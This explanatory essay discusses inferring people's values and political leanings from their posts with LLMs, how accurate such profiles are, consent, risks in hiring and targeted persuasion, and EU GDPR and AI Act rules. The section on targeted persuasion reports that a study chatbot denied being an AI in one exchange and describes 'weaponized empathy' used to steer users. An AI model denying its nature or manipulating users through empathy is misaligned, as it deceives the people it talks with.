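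In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues describe the links between values and behaviour in earlier research as usually weak to moderate, and argue that they are stronger among people who consider the value important. Analyses that combine many studies similarly find consistent but limited links. In *Values and religiosity*, Saroglou, Delpierre and Dernelle (2004) combined 21 samples from 15 countries (8,551 people) and found that religious people tend to favour conservation values. Hurst, Dittmar and colleagues (2013) combined research on materialistic values, a narrower concept than Schwartz's, to estimate how strongly they are associated with less concern for the environment and less environmentally friendly behaviour.

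Much of this evidence has the same weakness as the work of Boyd and colleagues, except that here it favours the questionnaire. People who describe themselves as kind on one form will tend to describe themselves as helpful on the next. A fair comparison needs an outcome that participants neither wrote about nor reported, such as donations in a payment record, attendance at a voluntary event or a laboratory choice involving real money.

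If text scores improve the prediction of donations beyond what the questionnaire achieves alone, the improvement has two possible explanations. The text may contain something that the questionnaire misses, or the gain may come only from having a second measure, because two imperfect measures of the same thing predict better together than either does alone. Researchers should therefore check whether adding a second questionnaire would improve the prediction as much.

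### Asking people who know the writer

Family, friends and colleagues see things that never reach the internet. They would know about the man who does everything for his family and finds public declarations embarrassing, and probably about the selfish man too. Their ratings of someone's values are about as stable over time as that person's own, so they are reliable enough to be useful.

Ratings from people who know the writer have their own biases, since people tend to give favorable descriptions of those they like. A colleague may also know only how the writer behaves at work. Averaging ratings from several people in different parts of the writer's life would help.

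The raters should not be regular readers of the posts. If a friend knows someone mainly through Facebook, the friend and the LLM have read the same text, so the friend's rating is not independent evidence. Researchers should ask raters how often they see the writer in person and how many of the writer's posts they read.

Such a study could concentrate on the cases where the methods disagree. Suppose 400 people have a questionnaire score and a text score for benevolence, and the two are far apart for 60 of them. The researchers could ask three acquaintances of each of these 60 people to rate that person's benevolence, then check which score the ratings are closer to. This would require far fewer ratings than covering all 400 people, and would directly address which score to believe when the two disagree.

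Until someone does this, the kind of disagreement is some guide. These are judgements, and exceptions will be common:

| Disagreement | Which to believe |
|---|---|
| The person rates a value high and the posts never mention it | The questionnaire |
| The person rates a value high, but many posts from different years show them choosing against it | The text, especially if they had a reason to flatter themselves |
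| The person rates a value low and the posts mention it often because of their job | The questionnaire |
| The person's answers to the questions about one value contradict one another | Neither, until the researcher has asked again |
| The text score rests on a few posts or on one quarrel | The questionnaire |

The questionnaire is more often the better guide because it covers every value, which everyday text may not. I would want several independent posts, and a human reader's interpretation of them, before telling anyone they are wrong about what matters to them.

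### Values on reflection and values in daily life

Both measures may also be right, because the questionnaire records what a person endorses on reflection, while the posts record what takes up their time. A woman might put her family well above her career on the PVQ, and would give up her job if she had to choose, but still spend most of her week and most of her posts on work.

Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) make a similar distinction in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* between "value traits", which are what is important to a person in general, and "value states", which are what is important to them during a particular activity. For example, someone who values benevolence highly may not be thinking of it while filling in a tax return. To measure states, they contacted 374 people seven times a day for a week and asked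 what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes and how important each of nine values had been to them while doing it.

*Testing the Circular Structure and Importance Hierarchy of Value States* reports on 13,873 activities by 374 people. The values they considered important at the time formed Schwartz's circle only when they had chosen the activity themselves. Much of what people post about, such as exams, shifts and delayed trains, is not something they chose. So if a text profile doesn't fit the circle, the labels may be wrong, or the posts may be mostly about obligations. An LLM could separate posts about choices from posts about obligations, which might bring the profile closer to the questionnaire.

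People can apparently narrow the gap between the values they endorse and how they live. Karlstad University's *Imagine the future helps us live more in line with our values* (2026) describes an experiment in which just over 1,000 people wrote about a day in their future, either a few weeks away or much later. Those who imagined the distant future went on to live more in line with their values and paid less attention to everyday distractions. Someone trying to make such a change could find the difference between their text and questionnaire profiles more useful than either profile alone.

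Schwartz's definition of values is closer to what the questionnaire measures. A profile of what occupies someone's days should therefore have a different name, or readers will mistake it for a better measure of values.

The idea that the methods measure different things can also explain away any poor result, so it needs its own test. Researchers could take people with a long archive of text, give them the PVQ-RR, and then ask them about their activities and values several times a day for a few weeks, as Skimina and colleagues did. If the text scores match these daily reports better than the questionnaire does, while the questionnaire better predicts deliberate decisions such as votes and large donations, the two methods capture different sides of a person. If the text scores predict neither, their disagreement with the questionnaire is probably error.

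## Privacy, consent and what the profiles may be used for

How accurate a profile needs to be depends on its use. The evidence so far suggests that, for a typical value, scores from text correlate with questionnaire scores at perhaps 0.3 to 0.4 across people. That can be enough for research on large groups, but it is too low for decisions about one person.

### What a given accuracy permits

If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the chance that they put a person in the same half of the population is:

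chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Here r is the correlation and arcsin(r) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is r. For a correlation of 0.3, the angle is 0.305. Dividing it by π and adding 0.5 gives about 0.60, so the chance is about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

| Correlation | People in the correct half | People in the top tenth by text who belong there | People a study needs, compared with a questionnaire |
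|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 22% | 11 times as many |
| 0.5 | 67% | 32% | 4 times as many |
| 0.7 | 75% | 47% | Twice as many |

Studies of groups can tolerate low accuracy because random errors mostly cancel out. Suppose people in two cities differ slightly in how much they value tradition, by a fifth of the typical spread between people. A questionnaire would probably detect this with about 400 people in each city. Text scores that correlate with the questionnaire at 0.3 would need 1/r² times as many, or about 4,400 per city, which is easy to reach with public posts.

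A larger sample doesn't help if the errors differ between the cities. If people in one city mostly post about football and people in the other about church events, the LLM may find a difference in values that is really a difference in topics. To check for this, the researchers should give a questionnaire to a few hundred people in each city.

When a decision concerns one person, the error in their score isn't averaged out across other people. If text scores and questionnaire scores correlate at 0.3, knowing someone's text score narrows the likely range of their questionnaire score by only about 5%. At a correlation of 0.5, the range narrows by 13%.

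### Consent

Before people answer a questionnaire, a researcher normally explains the study and asks whether they want to take part. They can refuse, skip a question or stop halfway. Passive collection skips the explanation and the request, because whoever collects the text doesn't need the writer's cooperation. The writer may never learn that the profile exists and so have no chance to correct it.

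People can post publicly without agreeing to have a program infer their values, even though anyone may read the posts and form an opinion of them. Someone who posted about her divorce in 2012 expected her friends to read it, and couldn't have agreed to an analysis that no program could yet do. A program can also read far more posts than a curious neighbour could. At the prices in the EAVIT test, labelling 3,000 posts costs about 25 cents, so profiling a town of 40,000 people from 3,000 posts each would cost about $10,000.

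Researchers can ask for consent without undermining the method if they use only what people wrote before the invitation. The sample will be less complete because some people will refuse and others will delete posts, but those who remain will know what they agreed to.

The writer's consent doesn't cover the other people in the text. In the month-long chatbot study, one participant discussed her mother's politics and another discussed his roommate's habits. Yun and colleagues point out that the system then starts to profile people who never agreed to it. Asking an LLM who holds each value in a post makes the writer's profile more accurate but adds to this problem. Having the LLM record only "someone else" for any value that isn't the writer's would partly address it.

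Seventeen of the 20 participants were concerned about companies using the technology to create value profiles, but 70% said they had not felt uneasy seeing an AI analyse their conversations. They had volunteered for a university study that encrypted their chats and promised to delete them, so they had reason to trust the people holding the data. When interviewers asked them to imagine showing the results to employers, friends or family, they often wanted an accurate picture for themselves but control over what others saw. Twenty young volunteers can't represent the public, and people unwilling to chat with a bot for a month may well be more worried.

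### Inferring political alignment

In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could distinguish Republicans from Democrats by what they wrote, including on subjects other than politics. They used 3,511 people on the debating site Debate.org who had stated their party, and about 2,000 people on Reddit whose comments in r/Conservative or r/democrats had been approved of by other members. They collected up to 100 recent comments from each Reddit user, leaving out any from those two groups.

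GPT-4o guessed a party for each text and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. For each person, the researchers kept the texts with the highest confidence and took the majority guess. The table gives F1 scores, for which random guessing would get 0.5:

| Site | Single non-political text | Person, from non-political texts | Person, from political texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate.org | 0.619 | 0.685 | 0.750 |
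| Reddit | 0.606 | 0.799 | 0.829 |

The two parties were almost equal in number, so a score of 0.799 means that GPT-4o was right about roughly four people in five. On Reddit, it did almost as well without the political comments.

Some of the texts labelled "non-political" are arguably political. On Debate.org, that label covers everything outside the politics category, including debates about religion (0.742) and about health, where "abortion" was among the most revealing words. But accuracy remained well above chance after Lee and colleagues filtered out texts that might contain explicit politics. Some of the clues were cultural, such as mentions of Tesla in discussions of cars and of Taylor Swift in discussions of music. Texts about sport, fashion and films generally revealed less.

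The people in the study had declared a party or were active in a partisan group, so the study doesn't show how well GPT-4o would do with people who seldom think about politics. But current models would probably do better than GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that people can run on their own computers, also did better than chance, so limits on the big companies' chatbots wouldn't prevent this use.

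Anyone who collects posts to measure benevolence could also use them to infer a person's political party. Deleting the value profile afterwards doesn't remove that risk if the researcher still has the posts.

### Social research

Text can show how the values people express change over decades, including in years when nobody ran a survey. Lee and colleagues suggest using their method to trace how words such as "swifties" (fans of Taylor Swift) acquire a partisan meaning. In a study like this, a wrong profile does little harm to the person it describes, because nobody acts on it.

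If a profile leaks, it can do more harm when it is accurate than when it is not. In a country that prosecutes people for what they post, a file of names with scores for universalism could help the police find likely dissidents. Researchers should separate names from text at the start, delete individual scores once they have calculated the group averages, and not publish averages for groups so small that readers could recognise the members.

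### Self-reflection

Some of the chatbot study's participants learned something from their profiles even when the scores were wrong. One woman had rated caring for nature 5 out of 6, but the LLM gave her 2. She thought the lower score was partly fair, because she cared about nature but did little for it. Another participant noticed from an AI imitation of him that he started sentences with filler words, and decided to stop.

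A wrong profile is more harmful when the person believes it, like the man who gave up his own answer about national security. Yun and colleagues add that a profile can present a passing state as a lasting trait, for example if someone chats mostly during exams. They think the risk is greatest for adolescents and people who are choosing a career or questioning their beliefs. An accurate profile can also hurt. For example, a man may not want his wife to read that his posts put ambition above family.

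An app for self-reflection should ask users for their own answers before showing them the profile. Yun and colleagues suggest giving reasons for and against each inference, showing how uncertain it is and linking it to the original messages. The app should also date the profile, leave out values it has no evidence for and let users delete everything.

### Personal assistants

With a profile of a user's values, an assistant that books travel could weigh price against comfort and carbon emissions without the user having to explain their priorities every time. If the profile is wrong, the user may not notice, because each choice looks reasonable by itself. The man whose cheap kebab counted as evidence that he didn't care about wealth might get poor advice about salaries for years.

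Passive inference is hard to justify for an assistant because the user is present and can answer a questionnaire in a few minutes. The assistant could use past chats to suggest a value and ask the user whether the suggestion is right. Even an accurate profile isn't enough to make the assistant trustworthy. Yun and colleagues note that a system can mirror someone's values and still act against their interests.

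### Targeted persuasion

A health service might recommend the same vaccine to one person as a way to protect their family and to another as a way to stay independent. If both messages contain the same facts, this seems acceptable to many people. A political campaign could use the same method to tell each voter only what they want to hear.

Weak accuracy hinders persuasion much less than it hinders fair decisions about individuals. Suppose a campaign has two versions of a message, one for each half of the population, and sends one to each of a million people. At a correlation of 0.3, about 600,000 people get the version meant for them, compared with 500,000 if the campaign chose at random. The campaign loses little by sending the wrong version to the other 400,000. Profiling can therefore be profitable even when it is too inaccurate to trust about any one person. Lee and colleagues warn that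 even people who carefully avoid posting about politics may become targets.

Persuasion is harder to notice in a conversation. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot's caring, understanding replies serve to steer users or extract information from them. They argue that people can sense one another's motives to some extent, and that a manipulative friend risks losing the friendship. A chatbot faces no such risk, and its users can't see what its makers trained it to achieve. People often miss human deception too, as confidence tricksters show, so the difference is probably one of degree. But a company can use a chatbot to deceive millions of people at once.

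Yun and colleagues didn't test this kind of manipulation, and their chatbot had no hidden aim. Still, the chatbot denied being an AI in one exchange quoted in the paper. The researchers recommend separating support from suggestions and letting users see the chatbot's reasoning. Showing the reasoning may not help much, because a fluent explanation can be persuasive. A stronger safeguard would be to forbid companies from using their assistants' profiles of users for advertising.

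### Hiring and screening

Employers already judge whether applicants share the organisation's values, often in unreliable interviews. Scoring applicants' text would be cheap and would apply the same procedure to everyone, but it could be only slightly more accurate than chance. Suppose 200 people apply to a care home, which keeps the 100 with the highest text scores for benevolence. If those scores correlate at 0.3 with actual benevolence, about 40 of the rejected applicants belong in the more benevolent half, compared with about 50 if the home drew lots. Scoring would also put people who rarely post at a disadvantage, and applicants would soon learn to post kind messages to raise their scores.

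More accurate profiles would also make it easier for employers to discriminate. A score for tradition partly reflects religion, and a low score for conformity might identify people likely to join a union or report misconduct. An employer could use these scores to reject such applicants without asking about any of this. No safeguard seems good enough to justify using the profiles in hiring, especially since a trial shift would show directly how an applicant treats the residents.

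### What EU data-protection law covers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has no special rule for personal values. But its Article 9, which the law firm Wyrick quotes in *Special (Category) Edition*, prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, among other things. Exceptions include processing with the person's explicit consent and processing for scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law and suitable safeguards.

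The EU Court of Justice has ruled that the prohibition covers some inferred information. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* describes the 2022 case, C-184/20, which concerned a Lithuanian law on declarations of interests. The authorities published the declarations online, and these could name a person's spouse or partner. The Court held that the name could reveal someone's sexual orientation, and that Article 9 covers data from which a reader can work this out "by means of an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". Brooks's *May you inadvertently be processing special category data* discusses a later case about an online pharmacy, in which the Court held that data indirectly revealing someone's health count as health data even if the company never meant to process any.

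Lawyers still argue about how far the reasoning in the 2022 ruling extends, a question the privacy association IAPP raises in *A view from Brussels*. A partner's name makes the deduction nearly certain, while a value profile supports only a guess. The ruling may still cover a guess, because it applies to any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information, as the law firm Matheson reports in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court also held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct.

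It is also unclear whether a value counts as a philosophical belief. A score for stimulation probably reveals no protected belief, but a score for tradition may reveal a person's religion. The posts will often contain political or religious statements, so researchers would be wise to treat the whole collection as sensitive.

Article 9 has an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public". In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), which concerned this exception and personalised advertising on Facebook, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a man's public remark about his sexual orientation did not by itself entitle Meta to process other data about it. By similar reasoning, the exception would cover a vote that someone announces by posting "I voted Green", but not a party preference that an LLM infers from their posts about cycling and Taylor Swift. No ruling has yet applied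 this reasoning to value profiles.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, and personal data remain subject to the GDPR as well. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. That definition covers automated evaluation of someone's personal aspects, such as preferences, interests or behaviour, so it almost certainly includes value profiles. This is how the main uses stand in December 2026:

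| Use | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Research with a system built solely for science | Outside the Act |
| An app for self-reflection | Not high-risk just because it profiles people |
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Messages intended to influence how people vote | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Predicting crime solely from someone's profile | Banned since February 2025 |
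| Manipulation that distorts behaviour and causes significant harm | Banned since February 2025 |

High-risk systems are legal, but they must meet requirements such as documentation and human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive areas, including employment and elections. A system for one of these areas can sometimes be exempt from the high-risk category, for example if it only performs a narrow procedural task. But it is always high-risk if it profiles people, according to the legal text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*.

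The European Commission's *Employment* applies this rule to background checks that combine official records with an applicant's social-network history and online activity to produce a risk score. The Commission considers these checks high-risk, with no exception. It doesn't consider a tool that helps jobseekers find suitable vacancies high-risk, provided that only the jobseeker sees the results. Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself change the classification, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, which describes the Commission's draft guidelines.

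The high-risk duties for these areas were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by 16 months, to December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an official timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new date. Until then, applicants profiled by an employer have to rely mainly on the GDPR and employment law.

The European Union's *Article 5* (2024) prohibits systems that sort people by their biometric data to infer their political opinions or their religious or philosophical beliefs. The ban doesn't cover inferences from the content of written posts, because biometric data come from characteristics such as a face or voice. It could apply to a recorded interview if the system analysed the voice.

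It is less clear how the ban on manipulation applies to an empathetic chatbot, because someone would have to show that the chatbot distorted the user's behaviour and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. The Commission also wants to amend parts of the GDPR, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, so the rules on sensitive data may change.

The AI Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and the GDPR has a similar exemption. Someone who pastes a new flatmate's posts into a chatbot and asks what he values probably breaks neither law, although the flatmate has no more say in it than a job applicant whom an employer profiles.
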